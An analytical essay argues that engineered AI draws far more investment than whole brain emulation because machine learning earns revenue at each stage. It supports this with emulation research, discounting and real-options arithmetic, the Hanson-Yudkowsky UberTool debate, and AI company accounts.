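# Why Investors Fund Machine Learning and Not Brain Emulation

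## The two routes and the argument about their funding

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Nobody has managed it yet, even for a worm. It is one of two broad routes to a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work. The other is engineered AI, which people design and train without copying any particular brain. Today that means machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples it is given. The chatbots and coding assistants now on sale were made this way.

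The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares the two routes to two ways of getting an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program from scratch, which requires working out what it does, or port it by translating it piece by piece, which requires knowing only the language. Emulation is like porting because it needs a good account of how single neurons (the brain's signalling cells) respond to one another, but no theory of how billions of them produce thought. Engineered AI is like rewriting, although developers now need less understanding than the comparison implies, because training finds much of the program for them.

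### What an emulation requires

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what a brain does, mapping how its parts connect, and building a computer model from both.

Researchers record neural activity in a living animal by inserting electrodes that pick up electrical signals, or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. They use the recordings to set the adjustable numbers in the model, such as how fast a neuron recovers after firing, and later to test the model. Coverage is still poor. Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, capture roughly half of them when the worm is immobile and less than a third when it crawls freely.

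Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice to produce a map of neurons and their connections, called a connectome. The field that makes these maps is connectomics. The software makes mistakes, such as losing a thin branch partway along, so people have to check the reconstruction and correct it. This proofreading is slow and expensive in mammals. Researchers have full connectomes for *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but nobody has one for a mouse.

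In the model, each neuron becomes a set of equations, and the connectome determines which neurons send signals to which. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published such a model of the whole fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the digital taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns resembled those of real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act each of feeding and grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, learn or court. Schons attributes the shortfall to missing data. A single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, far more than the worm has, yet there is still no good model of the worm.

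A model can give the right outputs without being an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the field still uses as its reference point, call a model a simulation if it mimics the outward results and an emulation if it also mimics the internal causes. Their formal version describes a system by a state x that changes under a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces outputs O through a second rule g:

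x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until the copy diverged from the original, and no model could meet the strict definition for long. The roadmap suggests a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in a brain.

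Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would most likely make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A model's size doesn't show which of the two it is. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. As Schons explains, the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have had. The result was a human-sized simulation that could not have done any paid work.

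### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting engineered AI first starts from what each route can sell on the way.

1. Machine learning yields saleable products at every stage of its development, and better models earn more.
2. Emulation earns little until it is nearly complete.
3. Investors favour returns that come early and that they can test as they go.
4. So engineered AI receives far more money than emulation.
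5. Money speeds a technology's arrival.

Therefore engineered AI probably comes first.

The funding argument is about who has an incentive to pay for each route and which route would succeed first. It assumes that emulation could work, which some people dispute. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that a faithful model would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make the project infeasible. A 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, questions whether an emulator could direct a body to catch a baseball without having lived in that body while it learned. If either objection is right, engineered AI wins by default and the funding argument is unnecessary.

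The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that emulation is not so much easier than AI that it could arrive first on a small budget. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only probable. Step 3 covers investors who want a return, so a government or a rich patron with other motives could undermine the argument by funding emulation.

Steps 1 to 3 are meant to explain step 4, but step 4 could be true even if they were false. Investors might neglect emulation because they have never heard of it, or because they agree with Jones. The funding gap is therefore weak evidence that the timing of returns caused it. Showing that timing was the cause requires separate evidence for each of the first three steps.

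Step 1 is the easiest to check, because AI companies report revenue. Checking it means finding out whether revenue rose as the models improved, and how much of it the companies spent on building the next ones.

The claim that emulation earns little until late would be wrong if someone built a good business on half-finished brain models, or on the tools for making them. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians as possible customers, because they want a quick way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments. Sandberg and Bostrom expected high demand for virtual test animals if developers could make them realistic enough. The argument therefore depends on how realistic a virtual mouse has to be before a drug company will pay for it, and whether developers would reach that point early or close to the end.

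Investors' preference for early returns should be visible in what they have financed, although some backers have waited a decade or more. How easily progress can be tested is a separate question, and opinion on it has shifted. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had the advantage because its goal seemed well defined, while AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. Machine learning has since gained benchmarks and paying customers. Brain modellers now have their first standard tests for predicting neural activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list the lack of agreed evaluation criteria among the field's main problems. A funder therefore has no accepted way to tell how close a partial emulation is to success, or whether progress has stalled.

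Checking step 4 requires adding up budgets, but headcounts give a first impression. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

The claim that money makes a technology arrive sooner is the hardest step in the argument to test, since nobody can rerun the past twenty years with the budgets swapped. How much money helps depends on what is holding a project up. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that extra funding can fairly easily buy more scanning capacity or computing power, but does much less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons. Some steps also take a minimum amount of time regardless of funding. Preparing brain tissue takes weeks, and lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start.

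Some of the money that goes into AI also speeds emulation, because the two routes share suppliers. The graphics chips that run brain models exist because other customers paid for them, and AI software now does most of the tracing in connectomics. I expect this to narrow the gap but not close it, because emulation also requires slicing and staining a brain, and cheap chips don't help with that.

### Where the argument came from

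The five-step argument has no obvious first author. Its parts appeared separately over about thirty years, several of them in work by people who expected emulation to win.

The conclusion predates the argument about funding. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec judged, without appealing to investors, that directly imitating nervous systems would be very slow because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious. He expected the fastest progress to come from robotics.

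They do appear a year later in Hanson, on the condition that AI turns out to be very hard. In that case uploads, as emulated people were then known, would be productive workers, and there would be "big money to be made" in funding them. Because models that were not quite good enough would probably go mad, the reward would come at the end of the project, and only if engineered AI had not already taken the work.

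The 2008 roadmap develops the funding half of the argument furthest. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies that emulation needs by who pays for them. Computers, games and virtual reality bring in their own revenue. Microscopy and image processing depend on research budgets and niche uses, so their funding is smaller and less steady. The areas specific to emulation, such as handling large amounts of brain tissue and identifying cells and synapses automatically, have the weakest backing and few researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought large investors would probably want solid demonstrations and a plausible path to profit, and that a firm would be unlikely to start without good prospects of owning what it developed. The roadmap does not compare emulation's funding with AI's to infer which will come first, though it does note that if human-level AI came first, some of the economic reasons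 for emulation would disappear.

Later that year, *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) supplied versions of steps 2 and 3. Hanson argued that an emulation has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human wage, and that most projects would fail within ten years because "few investments today are allowed a decade of red ink". From these premises, Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would fund attempts once one with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The scenario assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed, so the paper did not consider where else the money might go. In a 2011 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson called emulation the most likely way for the contents of human heads to end up in silicon, and added that it has a "sharp threshold" below which it does not work.

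Hanson bet on emulation because he was pessimistic about the alternative. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on the same theme, he described asking AI researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which at a constant rate implies that the whole journey would take two to four centuries. That projection now looks wrong. But Hanson's concession about emulation, which supports step 2, does not depend on the projection, and it carries some weight because he expected emulation to arrive first.

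Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the two routes side by side. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary and discussion from the same year, the book presents the technologies for emulation as attainable through incremental progress by very roughly mid-century. This is compatible with step 2, since progress can be steady for decades while income stays near zero. The summary also reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which respondents could choose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation got 0% among the hundred most cited AI authors and 46% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The result shows how little the leading AI researchers expected from emulation, although the question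 was not about funding or which route would come first.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post by djbinder, contains the last two steps. It estimates that human emulation will arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming investment stays at today's modest level, and that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years. Spending on the scale of AI's would "meaningfully shift timelines", but djbinder thinks it unlikely before AGI arrives. The post doesn't explain why investors would hold back, which steps 1 to 3 are meant to do.

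## How the timing of returns affects what investors will fund

Step 3 of the argument combines investors' preference for early returns with their preference for early information about whether a project is working. A project can offer either without the other. To separate the two, we need to define exactly what makes a payoff incremental or threshold.

### Income plotted against progress

Let x be a project's progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, and let R(x) be the yearly income its backers could earn by selling what exists at that point. The payoff is incremental if R(x) rises above zero while x is still small and keeps rising with x. It is a threshold payoff if R(x) stays near zero until x reaches some point x* close to 1, and then jumps to a large sum.

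Many projects fall in between, and for those the position of x* matters more than the label. If a product becomes saleable 30% of the way through, its curve has a step, but investors have to fund only the first 30% of the work before sales can begin.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, made a similar distinction. In their basic model, each stage adds costs, benefits arrive only when the last stage is complete, and the backer can stop funding the project at any point. In a second, "two-sided" version, the backer can also stop early and collect whatever the project is then worth, as when an oil company skips further surveys and starts drilling. An incremental project is better still for the backer, since it pays while the work continues.

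A threshold payoff doesn't necessarily mean a long wait or a high risk of failure. A toll bridge earns nothing until it is complete, but it may take only two years to build, and engineers finish most of the bridges they start. Long waits and high risks also occur without a threshold. A timber plantation takes decades to mature, but its owner can sell half-grown trees for less. Many new restaurants close even though they take money from the first evening.

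Travellers gain as much from a free bridge as from a toll bridge, but the builder of a free bridge earns nothing. The difference is appropriability, the share of an invention's value that its backers can keep. Low appropriability lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Emulation probably has a long wait and a high risk of failure as well as a threshold, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

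### What the backers of a threshold project need

A threshold project might cost $1bn a year for 20 years, earn nothing in that time, and have a 10% chance of working at the end. If delay didn't matter, success would have to be worth $200bn for the backers to break even, on average, on the $20bn they spent.

Delay does matter, because the backers could have put the money elsewhere. An investor's discount rate is the yearly rate at which they mark down money that arrives later. At 10%, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today. Seen from the other end, every dollar spent has to earn 10% a year until the prize arrives. If c is the yearly cost, T the number of years, p the chance of success and r the discount rate, the break-even prize V is

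V = (c / p) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

with each year's cost falling at the end of the year and the prize arriving at the end of year T. At 10%, compound interest turns the $20bn of spending into $57.3bn, and the one-in-ten chance multiplies that by ten, so the prize has to be worth about $573bn.

The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. The last column of the table adds a test after year 5.

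| Discount rate | Prize needed, no test | Prize needed, test after year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $200bn | $80bn |
| 5% | $331bn | $158bn |
| 10% | $573bn | $319bn |
| 15% | $1.02tn | $644bn |
| 20% | $1.87tn | $1.29tn |

Companies often use rates from the lower half of the table. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) cites a 1987 study by Lawrence Summers, which found that companies required returns of 8% to 30% to approve a project. The median was 15%, while the interest rate after tax relief was 4%.

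Applying the highest of these rates here would be a mistake, though, because the formula already counts the chance of failure through p. An investor who also raises r to cover that chance counts it twice. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, adds that uncertainty about how hard a project will be is mostly unrelated to the rest of the economy, so investors with many holdings can spread that risk and don't need a higher return for bearing it. The 10% row seems a better guide than the 20% row, and $573bn is already a very large prize.

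Suppose a second company also spends $1bn a year but has an incremental payoff, earning nothing in year 1, $0.2bn in year 2, and $0.2bn more each year after that. Its backers cover shortfalls of $1bn, $0.8bn, $0.6bn, $0.4bn and $0.2bn, a total of $3bn. From year 6, the company's income covers its costs. If the backers collect the surplus from then on, they recover their money with 10% interest during year 15, without a large payoff at the end. At 20% interest, they would still be about $0.5bn short in present value after 20 years. So early income doesn't make every project a good investment, even when the sales are guaranteed.

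This comparison also favors the incremental project by assuming that its sales are guaranteed. But if the sales never come, its backers can see this by the end of year 2, when they have spent $2bn. Without a test, the backers of the threshold project learn that they have failed only after spending $20bn.

### Releasing the money in steps

Few investors would commit 20 years of spending at once. Hillenbrand and Stafford describe how venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, pay in stages because most of those companies fail and lose everything. This staged financing lets the funds keep backing the promising companies and drop the rest. It can also help a threshold project, provided there is something to test.

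Suppose the 20-year project faces a test after year 5. It passes with probability 0.2, and if it passes, it goes on to succeed with probability 0.5. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but four times out of five the backers now stop after spending $5bn. Their expected spending falls from $20bn to $8bn. The break-even prize becomes

V = (F₁ + q × F₂) / (q × s)

where q is the chance of passing and s the chance of success after a pass. F₁ is the first five years' spending with interest up to year 20, which is $25.5bn at 10%, and F₂ is the same for the remaining 15 years, $31.8bn. The prize needed falls from $573bn to about $319bn, although the technology is no more likely to work than before.

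The test cuts the required prize by about half at a 5% discount rate, but by less than a third at 20%. The saving is proportionally smaller at higher rates because the money spent before the test, which backers have to spend either way, has the longest time to accumulate interest.

For the same reason, the date of the test matters a lot. With a 10% discount rate, holding the same test after year 1 would lower the required prize to about $163bn, while holding it after year 15 would lower the prize only to $524bn.

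The required prize also depends on the test's accuracy. The test in the example passes every project that would eventually succeed and about one in nine of those that would fail. If it passed half of those that would fail, the required prize would be about $430bn, even with the test in year 5. Emulation's lack of agreed evaluation criteria is therefore a financial handicap, because its backers would have trouble knowing when to stop, even though they could do so at any time.

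Staging also changes who can afford to invest. An investor who joins just after a test is passed faces 15 more years of spending and an even chance of success, and needs a prize of about $64bn just to recover that spending. The work before the first convincing test is therefore the hard part to finance. If a government or a patron paid for it, private investors could have a much easier decision.

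### Why early information is worth money

Economists have a general account of this, called real-options theory. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Dixit and Pindyck argue that an opportunity to invest works in much the same way. A company can spend the money now, later or never, and it can wait to learn more before deciding.

Business schools usually teach that a project should go ahead if its net present value is positive, meaning that its expected income exceeds its expected costs after both are discounted. Dixit and Pindyck point out that this rule leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind.

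Pindyck gives the example of a project whose first phase costs $1. There is a 0.5 probability that this phase finishes the project, and otherwise the company needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, but the expected cost of finishing it is $3, so under the usual rule the company should refuse. However, the first phase reveals whether the second is needed, and the company can abandon the project if it is. The expected gain is then half of $2.80, less the $1, or $0.40, so the first phase is worth funding.

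Under real-options theory, waiting to invest can also be the better choice. In Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a company can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building today has a net present value of $300, compared with $386 for waiting a year and building only if the price rises.

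The examples lead to opposite conclusions because investors can learn how hard the two-phase project is only by spending money on it, whereas the price of widgets will change whether or not anybody builds a factory.

Emulation has both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody will find out how much detail a working brain model needs without paying for experiments, which is a reason to start. But the price of computing will change whether or not anyone funds emulation, and so will the prospects of engineered AI, which could take the market first. Those are reasons to wait, and a threshold project loses little by waiting. An incremental business that delays by a year loses sales almost at once, while a project that would earn nothing for 20 years only postpones income that is already two decades away.

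Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, calculated how valuable a project must be to justify investment when it takes years and earns nothing until it is complete. They treat such a project as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the right to make the next. In their example, a factory costs $6m, the company can spend at most $1m a year, and the value of a finished factory changes unpredictably during construction. With $5m still to spend, the next payment is worthwhile only if a finished factory would be worth at least $9.49m today. Part of the difference between that value and the remaining $5m compensates for the delay, and part for the possibility that the value will fall before the factory opens. They also found that uncertainty discourages investment more strongly when building takes time.

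Roberts and Weitzman reached a more encouraging result for uncertain research. Let μ be the expected benefit at completion, σ the standard deviation of that estimate (a measure of its uncertainty), and C the expected cost of finishing. The backer should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over values of at least μ. The surprising consequence is that if σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the next stage can be worth paying for even when the expected benefit is slightly below zero. The backer will probably quit, but quitting early is cheap and the rare good outcome is very good.

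Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied this model to making liquid fuel from coal, using data from mid-1980. They assumed a $10bn development programme that would lead, after ten years, to an industry producing a million barrels a day. The programme was worth continuing as long as the fuel looked likely to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. If the decision had been all or nothing, any expected premium over oil would have ruled the programme out. They criticised what they called a "Manhattan Project mentality", and thought the useful question was whether synthetic fuel looked promising enough to investigate further.

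That could be a good case for funding emulation, since the uncertainty is huge and a first stage would be small compared with the whole project. But the model depends on uncertainty shrinking steadily as the money is spent. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that when half the expected cost remains, half the uncertainty remains too. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would work almost as well as continuous review. The stages do have to reveal something about the final outcome. If five years of work on a brain model leave its backers no better able to predict whether the finished emulation will work, the right to stop is worth very little.

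Revenue is unusually good information about a company's prospects, partly because customers help cover the cost of getting it. An oil company, by contrast, has to pay for a seismic survey to find out whether a field is worth drilling. A laboratory benchmark can show that a model performs some task, but a sale shows that somebody wanted the task done at that price. Sales also keep providing evidence, and they are measured in money, like the return the investor hopes for.

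Sales are also harder for managers to exaggerate than technical progress reports. Pindyck describes an extension of Roberts and Weitzman's model by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, in which investors pay for a project and managers with different interests decide whether to continue it. Because the two sides have different information about the project's cost, too many projects end early. Audited revenue gives both sides the same facts, although a company can still inflate it by selling below cost, and customers may like an early product that doesn't lead to further progress.

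Venture capital has moved in the direction this theory predicts. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that with a very new technology it is virtually impossible to know a venture's potential except through a series of investments. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors had begun giving small sums to more startups and abandoning them more readily. As a result, the share of investment shifted toward innovations whose prospects show quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. The study isn't about emulation, but it directly supports step 3, and emulation fits the description of the technologies that lost share.

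### UberTool

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards, includes a thought experiment about an extreme case of the threshold payoff. In the opening post, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing an odd business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars using each better tool to help make the next. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

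Hanson grants that with so much to gain, even a very tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. But it is hard to see what evidence would justify believing in that chance, because UberTool, by design, sells almost nothing that outsiders could judge it by.

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. He would also be "highly skeptical" of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't behave that way.

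If the most sincere projects of this kind aren't pitched as businesses, ordinary investors, who have to justify their decisions by cash flows, will tend to miss them. The natural backers would be people who care about the outcome for its own sake. This applies less to emulation, because its promoters can point to an ordinary source of income, the work that emulations would do.

Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become dramatically more productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how directly a system's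 output improves the system itself, and thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't.

If Hanson is right about Engelbart, a project that sells nothing loses the customers who would have found its faults, as well as income and a way of reassuring its backers. UberTool could fix this by selling its tools, but an emulation project cannot sell half-finished models if they are of no use to anyone.

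### Whether a large enough prize is enough

One objection is that a machine able to do all human work would be so valuable that any chance of building it should attract investors. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since for any p above zero, some value of V is large enough to break even. Hanson's 2008 forecast of dozens of funded emulation projects relied on similar reasoning.

However, the required prize grows quickly as the chance of success shrinks. In the 20-year example, with a 10% discount rate and no test, the prize must be $5.7tn for a 1% chance and $57tn, roughly half of the world's yearly output, for a 0.1% chance. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by looking at an early brain model, so an investor can't know which prize to ask for.

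Hanson attacked the weak point in a later post about predictions of explosive AI growth, "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". The title refers to dot-com companies' sales forecasts, which stayed flat for a while and then rose steeply. In Hanson's example, a business seeking $1m considers many models of demand, and in nearly all of them demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. The slow cases lose most of the money and the fast ones bring in billions, so the business argues that it is a great investment even if a fast case has only a 0.1% chance. If a fast case brought in $2bn, the expected return would be $2m on the $1m invested.

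The multiplication is correct. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and he considered this record better evidence than a count of imaginable models. Yudkowsky answered that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had created enormous demand, and that other people's foolish forecasts were not evidence against them. Hanson agreed that such things happen, but maintained that being able to model an explosion is little evidence that one will occur.

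I think Hanson's position was the better advice for investors. Google isn't much of a precedent for UberTool in any case. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reports that two venture capital firms each put $12.5m into Google in 1999, when it was a new company that claimed to have a superior search engine. Anyone could check that claim by typing in a query, so the investors could see whether the product worked before gambling on whether the company would make money.

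Even an investor who knew that the chance of success was exactly 10% would struggle to act on it. A fund can normally cope with a low chance of success by making many investments. But ten independent copies of the 20-year project would cost $200bn, and there would still be a 35% chance that all of them failed. Real emulation projects also wouldn't be independent, because one wrong assumption about neurons could make them all fail.

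The objection is stronger when the project is cheap. The required prize is proportional to the yearly cost, so at $100m a year it would fall from $573bn to $57bn. A rich investor might reasonably take that bet, and the preference for early returns would then not keep investors from funding emulation. The strength of the funding argument therefore depends partly on what emulation would cost.

The size of the final prize can't easily justify choosing emulation over engineered AI, since both routes lead to machines that could do human work. If the final prizes and the chances of winning them are similar, an investor should prefer the route that also pays along the way. In the worked example, the incremental company repaid its backers at 10% even with no final prize, so any chance of one was a bonus. To prefer emulation, an investor has to believe either that it is much more likely to succeed,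 as Hanson did, or that it is much cheaper.

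## How revenue pays for the next generation of AI models

Sales of one AI model help to pay for the next, a loop called revenue feedback. But each new generation of models has tended to cost more than the last, so a company's sales can grow every year and still leave it dependent on investors. In the 20-year example, the incremental company's costs instead stayed at $1bn a year until its sales overtook them.

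A company starts by renting or buying computing power and training a model. It sells subscriptions to individuals and charges businesses for what they use. The sales bring in money, and they also show investors who is buying, how much they spend and whether they come back. If the evidence is good, investors add money of their own, often far more than the sales brought in. The company spends both sums on computing and staff for the next model, and if customers prefer that model, they buy more. In its simplest form:

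next budget = reinvested revenue + outside capital

or, in symbols,

Bₙ₊₁ = s × Rₙ + Kₙ

Bₙ₊₁ is the research budget for the next model and Rₙ is the revenue from the current one. The share s is the fraction of revenue left after the company pays for serving the model to customers, marketing and administration. Kₙ is the money from investors and lenders.

K depends on the revenue investors expect in later years, which they judge largely from R. An extra dollar of sales can therefore add much more to the next budget than the few cents of profit on it. But K can also collapse while R is still rising, if investors decide they expected too much. A company is safe from such a collapse only when s × Rₙ is at least Bₙ₊₁, so that each model brings in enough money to fund the next.

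### When models speed up research

AI companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments. If that makes researchers twice as productive, a $10bn budget achieves as much as $20bn would have without the models. The next model then arrives sooner and may help even more. This second feedback loop increases the progress companies make per dollar, in addition to the larger budgets that revenue gives them.

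Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the second loop as central to its business. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop" as the core business plan in the prospectus, and reports that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in an amended version, filed in November, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This forecast is based on internal estimates and appears in a document meant to sell shares, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do than of how far it has got.

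Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, would run the second loop alone and keep its tools secret. Anthropic sells the same kind of tool that its engineers use, so investors can see what thousands of other businesses pay for Claude, even though they can't easily tell how much it speeds up research inside the company.

### What the accounts show

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and doesn't publish full accounts. Zitron published figures from its audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07bn covered 38% of the $34bn it spent that year.

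It would be natural to conclude that sales paid for more than a third of OpenAI's next models. In fact they paid for none of the research. Serving customers cost $7.5bn, sales and marketing $5.73bn and administration $1.57bn, which together come to $14.8bn, more than the company's whole revenue. Reinvested revenue was about −$1.7bn, and outside capital had to fill that hole as well as pay for research:

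$19.2bn research budget = −$1.7bn + $20.9bn

This count is harsh because marketing is partly an investment in later sales. If OpenAI had spent nothing on marketing and still made the same sales, it would have had about $4bn left, a fifth of what it spent on research.

Research takes time to produce revenue, so it may be fairer to compare revenue with the previous year's research spending. OpenAI spent $7.8bn on research and development in 2024. In 2025, its revenue less the cost of serving customers was $5.6bn. Even before paying for marketing and administration, OpenAI was not earning enough from its products to repeat the research behind them, let alone fund a budget more than twice as large.

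Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025. Its operating loss that year was more than $8bn, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Given its sales in the first nine months and the rate they had reached by December, its revenue can't have been much above $4.8bn, so it covered at most about 38% of its costs.

Then the two companies diverged. The table gives revenue as a share of operating costs. The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus, as reported by Rijo and in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 was calculated by subtraction. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the press reports behind OpenAI's 2026 figure.

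| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | $12.5bn | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | 38% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | 48% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $1.2bn | $3.3bn | 36% |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | 109% |
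| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% |

OpenAI's 2026 row uses an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, and adjusted figures usually leave out some real costs. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a loss of $13.5bn for the same quarter, which would lower the share covered to 43%.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all of its costs, including research for its next models, mainly because each dollar it spent on computing brought in more sales than before. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

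Anthropic's profit lasted one quarter. In the next quarter, it rented $5bn of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and took a $2bn charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Anthropic paid no cash for the charge that quarter, and its revenue covered all its other costs.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, but $72.4bn of that came from an accounting rule about notes that convert into shares. The notes had become more valuable because the shares had, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Over the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9bn more cash than they used.

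The companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic look bigger relative to OpenAI than it would under a common rule, but it hardly changes the share of Anthropic's costs that revenue covers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. If those companies kept a fifth of that revenue, subtracting their cut from both revenue and costs would lower the latest share from 97% to 96%.

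By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141bn in its lifetime and still had $131bn of it, but it kept raising money because it needs to pay for what it has agreed to buy. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports commitments of about $895bn, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as spread over the next two decades. That averages about $45bn a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. One profitable quarter would not be enough for a company to sign such contracts unless its suppliers and investors expected sales to keep growing.

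OpenAI needs outside capital sooner. It projects that it will spend $278bn more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

### Whether better models earn more

Step 1 also includes the claim that income rises as models improve. The two have risen together over a few years. OpenAI went from almost no revenue in late 2022 to more than $20bn a year in 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $87m in January 2024 and $47bn in May 2026.

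New customers account for part of that growth, but existing ones also spend much more. Anthropic's prospectus reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers it already had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. They most likely spend more because the product has become more useful to them.

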